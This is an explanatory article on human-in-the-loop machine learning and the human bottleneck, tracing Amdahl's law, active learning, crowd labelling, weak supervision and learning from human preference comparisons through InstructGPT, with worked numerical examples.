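# Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning and the Human Bottleneck

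## The human steps in machine learning, and how one step limits the rest

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people carry out one or more of the steps in building a computer system that learns from data. They label the data, rate the results and decide what to build next. Each of these steps takes somebody's time, and when the machine work around it becomes fast, the human step limits the speed of the whole process, a limit called the human bottleneck.

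A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable settings. Training runs the model on an example, measures how far its output is from the output the developers wanted, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. For a program that names the animal in a photograph, a person supplies the wanted output by looking at each training picture and writing down "cat" or "heron". This answer is called a label. Many tasks have no single right answer. A news article can be summarized well in many ways, so a person may instead score the model's summary, and training then adjusts the model to produce summaries that score higher. Such a score is called a reward. Rewards can also come from sources other than people, such as the result of the game for a chess program.

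To evaluate a trained model, developers run it on examples kept out of training and count how many it gets right. For animal pictures, the count takes seconds because the labels already exist. For summaries, computer code or a plan for an experiment, somebody may have to read and judge every output.

### The feedback loop and the research loop

In the feedback loop, the model produces output, a person or a program judges it, and the judgement changes the model. The human steps are collecting and cleaning examples, writing instructions that tell labellers what counts as a right answer, labelling the examples, rating or comparing outputs, and correcting mistakes once the model is in use. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) sorts the research along the path of the data into preprocessing, annotation, and training and inference, where inference means running the finished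 model on new cases. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) reviews work that brings people into every step of a model's life cycle.

The research loop is a second, slower cycle around the first. It consists of choosing an idea, coding it, running the experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. For the animal recogniser, somebody decided it was worth building, picked a design, read the disappointing first results and guessed that the night-time photographs were the problem. For most of the field's history, people did every step except running the experiment. One turn of the loop can include a complete training run that uses many thousands of human labels.

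The feedback loop needs a great many small judgements. The people who make them are often interchangeable, and one wrong label in a million does little harm. The research loop needs few judgements, but they must come from people who are hard to replace, and a single bad judgement can waste a month.

Automation also doesn't reach every step at the same time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the making of a large model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Anthropic reports that Claude, its language model (a model that takes in and produces text), already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. This is a developer's report on its own product, so it needs outside confirmation.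 The division is still useful, because a claim that AI "does research" can refer to either half.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person can take part in either cycle in two ways. With a human in the loop, the process cannot continue until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A labeller is in the loop because there is no training example without the label. An engineer who watches the error curve of an overnight training run and can stop the run is on the loop.

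"Human-in-the-loop" is also an old term for simulations with a live operator, such as flight simulators. The contrast with "on the loop" owes much to military planning for drones. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems) forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The loop was the OODA loop, a soldier's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The argument for moving people out of it was speed, since the planners expected machines in 2047 to complete the cycle in micro- or nanoseconds.

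Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to classify robotic weapons. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command; an on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it; an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that supervision of an on-the-loop weapon can be very limited. It quoted the military writer Peter W. Singer on the American C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Singer said that operators have half a second to veto the gun's decision and that few are willing to contradict the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the habit of trusting an automated system against the evidence. Human Rights Watch therefore classed a weapon as fully autonomous if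 its human supervision was too limited to matter, even if an operator was formally on the loop.

Definitions of human-in-the-loop vary. The European guidelines of 2019 define it as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", according to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's note on them. A system that never pauses for a person could still meet that definition, so the definition doesn't settle whether people limit the system's speed. They do if the process has to wait for them. If they only watch, the process can run faster than they can, but it may continue well past the point at which they should have stopped it.

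Users of coding tools already make this trade for themselves. In February 2026 Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, some of them with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software. Experienced users tended to stop approving each action and let the tool proceed, in the longest sessions for more than forty minutes. They also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual, which suggests they were still paying attention but had moved from in the loop to on the loop.

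### Throughput, bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Throughput is the amount of work a process finishes in a given time, such as labels per day or experiments per week. A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the throughput of the whole process. If ten labellers produce 5,000 labels a day, but the one person who checks the labels can check only 1,000, the process yields 1,000 checked labels a day. Adding an eleventh labeller would lengthen the queue of unchecked labels without increasing the number checked.

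How much is it worth to speed up one part of a process and leave the rest alone? The standard answer goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was sceptical of the hope that many processors working side by side would make computers very much faster. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed in production work went on "data management housekeeping", and that this housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so that extra processors could not share it out. A dedicated machine might halve the housekeeping but would hardly cut it to a third. He concluded that the overhead alone would hold throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper has no equations. Later writers turned the argument into the formula that now carries his name:

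S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speed-up, the old total time divided by the new one. The symbol p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, is the time that doesn't change. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), but never passes it. Many versions, including the UMSL course page *Moore's Law*, replace s with N, the number of processors.

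In a hypothetical ten-hour research cycle, people spend two hours deciding what to try and what the results mean. The other eight hours go to coding, running experiments and collecting results, so p is 0.8. If a new tool makes that work 20 times faster, the eight hours shrink to 0.4 and the cycle takes 2.4 hours, which is about 4.2 times faster overall. Making the tool ten times faster again would save only about 22 more minutes, giving a cycle of 2.04 hours and an overall gain of 4.9 times. No further speed-up of this work can take the gain past 5 times, because the two hours of decisions remain. With the first tool in place, decisions take up 83 percent of the cycle, up from 20 percent. Halving the decision time would then cut the cycle to 1.4 hours, about 7.1 times faster than the original and a much larger gain than perfecting the tool would bring.

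The formula assumes a fixed amount of work in which each step waits for the one before, but real research often doesn't work that way. A researcher may run five such projects at once and decide about one while the machines work on the other four. If each decision takes two hours, she is already fully busy before the new tool arrives, and she finishes one cycle every two hours both before and after. Each project gets its answer sooner, but her throughput stays the same, so the formula overstates the gain in her output.

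Alternatively, she could keep the ten-hour cycle and use the tool to run more experiments. Each decision would then be based on work that used to take 160 hours, instead of eight. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) traces this argument to John Gustafson, who argued in 1988 that people use faster machines to solve bigger problems, not only to get answers sooner. The extra runs can be useful for trying a known method at a hundred different settings, but they are mostly wasted when each experiment depends on the last result.

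Amdahl was writing about processors, and Liang replaces his sequential share with human judgement. In Liang's model, a person working with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and take several steps by itself, spends effort on specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Automatic checks such as software tests reduce the verifying and correcting, but they do not remove the specifying, because knowing that an answer is wrong is not enough to know the right one. In one of Liang's simulations, the agent guesses the person's intention correctly 99 percent of the time, and human effort falls to 0.06 units per decision, of which 0.05 is checking. Doubling the size of the task still doubles the effort, but Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportionality, so the simulation illustrates the model and does not measure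 real work. Liang also notes that the assumption could fail, for instance if the agent learns what the person wants during the task. Growth models can produce a similar ceiling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that tasks only people can do cap research output even with unlimited computing.

The same reasoning applies to organisations, and Anthropic applies it to itself. As Claude produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck, and employees came up with more ideas than the company could pursue. But some limits on the research loop are not human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two real-world bottlenecks that benchmark scores leave out: researchers must manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. The first is a human limit, but part of the second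 is time spent waiting for the experiment. In the invented cycle, removing the person entirely leaves 0.4 hours only if the experiments can run that fast.

### Three ways in which a person limits a loop

A person can be the bottleneck for different reasons. They may work too slowly, cost too much, or be unable to judge the output, or there may be too few people who can do the work. These problems can look alike from the outside, but a remedy for one can be useless for another.

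When people can do a step well but are too slow or too few to do it often enough, an organisation can hire more of them, let them work in parallel, or save their attention for the cases that need it. It can also make the machine more reliable, so that the machine stops for them less often. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of no mistakes between human checks at 80 percent or more, a person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9 percent per step, the interval grows to 223 steps, and one person can supervise about ten times as much work.

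Cost is the limit when people are available but their judgement costs more than it adds. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023) separates the question of whether enough people are available from whether their contribution is worthwhile. Developers can tell which limit applies by raising the budget. If twice the money buys twice the labels, cost was the limit. If the field has only three specialists and they are fully booked, the extra money will mostly raise their fees. To reduce costs, developers can ask for fewer judgements, buy cheaper ones, or have a program or another model supply them.

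Some reviewers have enough time and charge a reasonable fee but cannot tell good output from bad. Hiring more of them does not help, because a hundred readers who cannot follow a proof are no better than one. If the same plausible error fools them all, their agreement only makes the proof look more reliable. Explanations from the machine may help, but the *Design Patterns* catalogue warns that they can convince people that wrong output is correct. It can help to break the output into pieces small enough to check, give the reviewer better tools, or find a test that does not depend on the reviewer's opinion.

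Two of these limits could explain a case at Anthropic. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that an automated reviewer run on every change to its code would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its own engineers, whom it counts among the best in the world at this work, had missed them. They may have been unable to see those bugs, or they may have needed another hour for each change. The figure does not show which explanation is right, and more reviewers would help only if the engineers lacked time.

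Inability to judge is also the hardest of the three problems to notice. Slow reviewers create a queue, and expensive ones draw complaints about the cost. Reviewers who cannot judge may approve work at the usual rate, so throughput looks normal and the errors turn up later, somewhere else. A remedy for slowness can also preserve this problem. If developers train a model to imitate reviewers who could not tell good output from bad, they get the same mistakes faster and at a lower price.

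## Labels from experts and crowds, 1988 to 2018

Some labels require hours of work or specialist knowledge. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that a trained linguist can need nearly seven hours to mark the individual sounds in one minute of recorded speech, and that marking the genes and diseases in a biomedical text usually takes a biologist with a PhD. Developers use active learning to reduce the number of labels they need from such experts. The program selects the examples for the expert to label, in the hope that a few well-chosen examples can replace many random ones.

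Angluin (1988) formalized the idea in *Queries and Concept Learning*. Her learning program can put certain kinds of question about an unknown concept to an "oracle". In her poker example, the concept is "the first hand beats the second". A membership query presents a specific pair of hands, and the oracle replies yes or no. An equivalence query proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", and the oracle either accepts it or returns a pair of hands for which it fails. Angluin doubted that a human expert could reliably answer equivalence queries, and showed that testing the rule on random labelled examples could replace them. A membership query needs only a label as its answer, and most later work on active learning kept to queries of this kind.

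### Ten labels instead of a thousand

Suppose that a single measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1, separates two classes. Examples are spread evenly along the scale, and those above an unknown threshold are positive while those below it are negative. To get at most one example in a thousand wrong, a model must place the threshold to within 0.001. If the examples to label are chosen at random, this takes on the order of 1,000 labels, because the labelled points must lie about 0.001 apart to locate the threshold that precisely.

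If the program chooses which points to label instead, it first requests a label at 0.5. If the label is positive, the threshold lies below 0.5 and the program next requests a label at 0.25; if it is negative, the next request is at 0.75. Each label halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so after ten labels the interval is 1/1,024 wide. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. An error of one in a million would take about a million random labels or 20 chosen ones.

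Most labels for randomly chosen examples are wasted. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) analysed this problem using the game of "high-low", in which one player guesses a number, here between 0 and 1, and the other replies "higher" or "lower". A guess is informative only if it falls inside the interval still in doubt. Once that interval is 0.01 wide, 99 out of 100 random guesses add nothing, while a guess at the midpoint always yields one bit.

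Halving isn't always possible. Angluin considered a concept that consists of a single string of n binary digits, much like a password. A membership query tests one string, and a "no" rules out only that string, so finding a ten-digit string can take 1,023 queries. The threshold problem, cut into steps of about 0.001, also has roughly a thousand possible answers but takes only ten queries. The number of queries depends on whether some question splits the remaining possibilities into two large groups.

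For most real models, nobody can calculate where the midpoint is. Seung and colleagues proposed approximating it with a committee of models. The program trains several models, each picked at random from all those that fit the labels so far, and looks for an example that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. A person labels that example, and the program retrains the committee and repeats the search. In high-low and in a simple neural network, the error eventually fell exponentially with the number of labels, though in the network the first labels helped hardly more than labels on randomly chosen examples. The time needed to find an example that split the committee grew in inverse proportion to the error, so the method is most useful when computing power is plentiful and the expert's time is the bottleneck.

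### Questions that people could not answer

The sums above hold only if every answer is right. With halving, one wrong answer sends the search into an interval that doesn't contain the threshold, and later answers can't correct the error. A labeller who is right 90 percent of the time gets all ten answers right only 35 percent of the time. If the developer asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to about 92 percent. This takes 50 labels, still far fewer than 1,000, but repeating the questions only works if the mistakes are independent slips.

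Labellers' answers are often unreliable close to a concept's boundary. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes errors that vary when a question is repeated from persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer and repeating it doesn't help. It also cites psychological research showing that people are inconsistent about where exactly a concept ends. Halving puts nearly all of its questions near that boundary. If labellers call an example positive 51 percent of the time, it takes around 10,000 answers to distinguish this from a coin toss with reasonable confidence, which cancels the saving from halving.

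The best-known failure of query learning was Eric Baum and Kevin Lang's experiment with handwritten characters, in which people answered the queries. Their earlier tests had used artificial problems in which one neural network had to learn to imitate another. On the larger problems, 150 hours of ordinary training left networks that fitted only 90 percent of the training data, so there was good reason to try queries. The target network could classify any input, however odd. In the handwriting experiment, according to Angluin and colleagues, a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered very inconsistently. Settles adds that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

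Angluin and colleagues responded to this failure with a model in which the labeller may say "I don't know". In one version, the final classifier may classify those examples either way. They reasoned that if a person can't tell whether a blurry digit is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter which one the program chooses.

Machine-made queries can work well when the answer doesn't depend on human perception. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed experiments on yeast and ran them with a laboratory robot. Each query was a combination of a mutant and a growth medium, and the label was whether the yeast grew. The system's choice of experiments cut the cost of materials 100-fold compared with choosing at random, and threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment.

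### Choosing among real examples

Sentences invented by a program of the early 1990s would have been hard to label, so Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, chose among sentences that people had already written. Their method, uncertainty sampling, needs only one model, as long as the model can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. The program applies the model to every unlabelled example and picks the few whose estimated probability of belonging to the category is closest to 50 percent. A person labels these, the program retrains the model on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats until the person is unwilling to label more.

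They tested it on Associated Press headlines, using ten rare categories, the most common of which covered about one headline in 200. Random sampling works poorly for such rare categories. If one headline in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually include none from it. Each run began with three known members of a category and added four chosen headlines at a time, for a total of 999 labels. The resulting classifier was usually as good as one trained on 100,000 or more random headlines, and in some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to match it.

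In six of the ten categories, a classifier trained on the 999 chosen headlines beat one trained on the full set of 319,463. Lewis and Gale took this as a warning that their training method made poor use of large sets. No one labelled anything during the experiment. The program looked up existing labels based on keywords, which were rough enough that an obituary of an ornithologist named James Bond was labelled as a story about bonds. The 500-fold figure therefore counts labels saved under rough but consistent labelling, and doesn't measure anybody's time. Lewis and Gale also left open the problem of how to tell how good the classifier has become and when to stop. The chosen examples can't show this because they aren't a fair sample, so a person still has to label some random ones.

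Ordinary gains are smaller. In Settles's example, a classifier that separates baseball messages from hockey messages reached 81 percent accuracy with 30 labelled examples chosen by active learning, compared with 73 percent with 30 random ones. Most of the published results he reviewed favoured active learning, but he conceded that failures may have gone unpublished, and he listed several studies in which it did worse than random sampling. In one of them, the benefit depended on the annotator, with a domain expert more useful for active learning and a novice more useful for random sampling. Examples chosen for one model are also biased towards it, so they may be less useful than a random sample if the developers later switch to a better kind of model.

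Active learning also has the expert answer questions without necessarily seeing what the model has learned. In 1998 the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues began helping biochemists group proteins by structure. The researchers would produce a grouping, the biochemists would examine it, and the researchers would try again. The project took substantially longer than they had expected. Most of the delay in such a cycle comes from the back-and-forth between people, which choosing better examples does not reduce.

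Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen wanted interface designers to be able to do the whole cycle themselves. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), their paper, presented Crayons, a painting tool for building programs that recognise things in camera images. Knox's course slides, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce a session from the paper. A designer paints over a little skin and a little background, and the program immediately shows how it would classify the rest of the picture. It misclassifies much of the hand as background, so the designer paints over more skin there. It then classifies some background as skin, and the designer corrects that too. After a few rounds, the designer has a usable skin detector.

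In Crayons, the person picks the examples by looking for mistakes. A few brush strokes label thousands of pixels, and training sets typically held around 100,000. The slow step was now training, which could take days with conventional methods, so Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, modified standard learning algorithms to respond quickly. This approach suits tasks in which a person can spot an error at a glance, but it would be of little use to the linguist with seven hours of sounds to mark.

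### Many cheap labellers

When labelling requires no expertise, a developer can recruit many people to do it. In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish presented in 2004, two strangers see the same picture and type words for it but cannot communicate. They score when they type the same word, and that word becomes a label. The players were volunteers who wanted to win, and the easiest way to agree with a stranger was to describe what was in the picture. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers a few cents for each. Employers there often manage workers by algorithm, and workers have complained that their concerns go unanswered. The low price depends partly on this lack of contact, because corresponding with thousands of workers would take a lot of time.

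*Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (Snow et al., 2008) compared Mechanical Turk labels with expert labels on five language tasks, including rating the emotion in headlines. Individual workers were less reliable than experts. Averaging several workers' answers partly cancelled their errors, and in the emotion task about four non-experts per headline were enough to match one expert. A fluent reader can do all five tasks, so the result is little evidence of how well non-experts would mark genes or speech sounds.

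Averaging treats a careful worker and a careless one alike. With some known answers, a developer could test the workers and give the careful ones more weight, but known answers are what the project lacks. Dawid and Skene had published a way around this in 1979, for doctors who recorded different answers about the same patient. It estimates the right answers and the reliability of each person together, using only the votes. Here three invented workers classify ten pictures as heron (H) or cat (C):

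| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | H | C | H | C | H | H | C | H | H | C |
| Ben | H | C | H | C | H | C | H | C | H | C |
| Cleo | H | C | H | C | H | C | C | H | C | H |

The calculation starts from the majority vote, which labels picture 6 a cat. Ana agrees with the majority on nine pictures out of ten, and Ben and Cleo on eight each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.

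The next step is to reconsider each picture using these estimates. If picture 6 is a heron, Ana was right and the other two were wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. If it's a cat, Ana was wrong and the other two were right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. Assuming herons and cats are equally common, the chance of a heron is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064), or 36 percent.

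The method then re-estimates each person's accuracy, using these probabilities instead of the majority's verdicts. For picture 6, Ana gets credit for 0.36 of a right answer, and Ben and Cleo for 0.64 each. Over all ten pictures, Ana's estimated accuracy is 0.89 and the others' is 0.76. The method alternates between the two steps until the numbers stop changing. The estimated chance that picture 6 shows a heron rises to 45 percent, then 49, then 52, and eventually settles at 72. Ana's accuracy ends at about 0.95, and Ben's and Cleo's at about 0.72.

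The method therefore overrules the majority, based on the workers' answers for the other pictures. Ana agrees with each of her colleagues on seven pictures, while they agree with each other on only six, as one would expect if she were usually right and they made separate mistakes. Ten pictures are far too few to rely on. The example also gives each worker a single accuracy, while the full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so that it can detect a worker who labels every picture a heron.

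The calculation's weak point is its assumption that labelers make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cleo both label a grey cat as a heron because they share the same misconception, the calculation treats their agreement as a sign of skill and lowers its estimate of Ana's accuracy, even though she labeled the cat correctly.

*ImageNet* (Deng and colleagues, 2009) showed how much could be done with cheap labels. The project set out to illustrate the nouns in WordNet, a dictionary arranged by meaning. The team collected candidate photographs from search engines and hired workers on Mechanical Turk to check them. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures and marked those that contained the object, which is much easier than naming an object from scratch. Some categories needed more votes than others, since nearly everyone recognises a cat but few people are sure of a Burmese cat. The team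 therefore rationed votes. They first collected at least ten for each picture in a sample from each category, used them to work out how much agreement was enough for that category, and then gathered votes on each remaining picture only until it reached that level.

ImageNet grew to millions of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network won the yearly ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to large networks trained on large labelled sets. The labels remained useful after the models that were current when workers made them had been replaced, and researchers used the same set in thousands of experiments. But somebody still had to pay for a new set for each new subject, and the crowd could not supply labels for X-rays or contracts.

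### Replacing the hand label

A doctor who labels a thousand reports often applies the same few rules to all of them. In *Snorkel*, Ratner and colleagues (2017) had experts write such rules as short programs called labelling functions. To find married couples in news articles, one function might vote "married" if the word "wife" appears between two names, another might vote "not married" if the text calls the two people brother and sister, and a third might check an old database. A function abstains when its rule doesn't apply. The same functions can run on a million new articles without extra human work, and when the definition of a label changes, the expert edits a few lines instead of relabelling everything.

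The functions are often wrong and often contradict each other. Snorkel estimates each one's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them, much as Dawid and Skene did for doctors, and combines their votes into a probability for each example. It then trains an ordinary model on these probabilities. The model can learn other clues that appear alongside the ones the functions look for, so it can recognise a couple in a sentence that no function covers.

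In a user study by the Snorkel team, subject-matter experts built models faster by writing labelling functions than by labelling by hand, and their models performed better than those trained on several hours of hand labels. The team was testing its own system, however, and quick rules are easier to write for sentences than for X-ray images. Labelling functions can also share errors, as crowd workers can. If two functions rely on the same misleading keyword, the system will give their agreement too much weight unless it models their dependence. This approach, known as weak supervision, moved experts from labelling individual cases to writing and debugging rules, but every new task still needed an expert.

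Self-supervised pretraining removed the need for human labels in the longest stage of training. The program hides part of an example and trains the model to predict it from the rest. In "the heron stood in the water", it can hide "water", and the right answer is already in the text. Two language models from 2018 were trained this way. OpenAI's GPT predicted the next word, and Google's BERT filled in hidden words using the surrounding words. A billion words of text supply about a billion questions with their answers. A person who answered one question per second without a break would need almost 32 years to answer that many.

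To predict missing words well, a model has to learn grammar, word meanings and many facts, all of which are useful for other tasks. Developers could then adapt a pretrained model to a particular task with a comparatively small labelled set, a second stage called fine-tuning. The size of the main training run now depended on text and computing power rather than hand labels.

People had written all of that text, usually without machine learning in mind. Developers still had to choose what to include and remove the junk. They also needed labels for fine-tuning and for tests, where a wrong label does more harm than it does among millions of training examples. The hidden word only records what somebody once wrote. It can't show whether a summary is faithful or advice is sound, so developers went back to people to compare whole outputs, and later paid specialists to write difficult training tasks.

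## Human preferences as a training signal, 2017 to 2022

People can often recognise a good result without being able to write down what makes it good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write one. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but demonstrations don't help if the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

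A model trained to copy human-written summaries receives no extra penalty for inventing a fact rather than choosing a different synonym. Researchers could also score summaries automatically with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE picked the same summary as human labellers about 57 percent of the time when the summaries came from an ordinary model, but only about 50 percent of the time, the same as chance, when they came from the paper's best models.

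The obvious remedy is to let a person give the reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a system in which the reward came from a human trainer. After about ten minutes of practice, a trainer spent about fifteen minutes teaching a program to play Tetris through positive and negative reinforcement. The program learned to predict the trainer's reward and used the prediction to choose its moves. Tetris can be learned quickly this way, but the reinforcement-learning systems of 2017 needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which was more than a person could reward by hand.

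### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only a small sample of human judgements. To train a model to summarise, developers have it write two summaries of the same article and ask a person which is better. When people have judged enough pairs, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to read an article and a summary and return a score, so that the summaries people chose tend to score higher. The first model then writes many new summaries, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to score higher. Its summaries now differ from the ones people judged, so the developers collect comparisons of the new ones, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

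Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent. In their simulated robot tasks, reward models fitted to comparisons also worked much better than models fitted to the true scores, whose scale varied a great deal. In video games, neither approach had a consistent advantage.

To get from "A is better than B" to a number for each, the developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

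P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two outputs. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so people should choose A 73 percent of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

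Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model currently scores A 1 point above B, it gives B only a 27 percent chance of being chosen. Training widens the gap a little if the person chose A, but pushes about 2.7 times as hard in the other direction if the person chose B, because that choice was less expected. Only the gaps between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. This left Stiennon and colleagues free to shift their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

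The formula also assumes that score differences add up, which the developers may not believe. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. The model can't represent preferences that run in a circle, or two groups of raters who want different things, because it gives each output only one score and treats a lasting disagreement between the groups as noise.

The reward model saves human time. If people supplied every reward, training could go only as fast as they could judge. In Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the model being trained wrote a million summaries. Their whole training set held 64,832 human comparisons, so judging each summary by hand would have taken about fifteen times as many judgements for a single run. The reward model scored the summaries at machine speed, and could score those from the next run without further human labour.

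### An hour of human time

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters compared pairs of one-to-two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds on average to answer. The program never saw the game's own score. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, apparently because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips of that game are confusing to watch. These were single runs, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

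In the best-known experiment, researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. No one had a formula for a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like one. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching the videos, so this was a demonstration rather than a measurement of performance.

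In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1 percent of what the program did, and the researchers estimated that their method reduced human interaction by roughly a factor of 1,000. By their calculation, a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and its roughly 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Even free labels would therefore have cut the total only from $61 to $25, a factor of about 2.4.

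"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used a committee like Seung and colleagues', showing people the pairs of video clips on which three reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

### Summaries and instructions

Judging a video clip takes a person three seconds, about as little effort as any human judgement requires. Comparing two summaries takes more work, because the person has to read both summaries and the original, and has to know what a good summary is. An earlier OpenAI project had failed on the last point, since its labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor.

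Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, therefore put a lot of work into training and supervising their labellers. They used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. New labellers went through paid training that showed them which summaries the researchers would have chosen and why. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time on a test set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

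Training on human feedback made the summaries much better. In 61 percent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable settings) to those written by the Reddit posters themselves. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the score of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 percent.

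The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, as well as the researchers' own time, so the team couldn't also have people put the same effort into writing excellent summaries and train a model on those. Without that experiment, the 61 percent result shows that comparisons work, but not whether they were the best use of the labellers' hours.

Cost also led Stiennon and colleagues to buy only one judgement for most pairs, since they wanted as many pairs as possible. Combining judgements did improve accuracy, though. On pairs that several people had judged, the majority view of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, against 72 percent for one labeller. Earlier projects on Mechanical Turk had found a similar gain from averaging. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, while doubling the model's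 size added 1.8.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which continued text plausibly but often ignored what the user had asked for. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings. The team used 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, for the reinforcement learning. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

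Ranking several answers at once produced more comparisons from each reading. A person who ranked four answers to a prompt produced six pairwise comparisons, and one who ranked nine produced 36. These comparisons overlap, so they are worth less than the same number of separate judgements. When the team shuffled them together like independent examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training data and did worse on new pairs.

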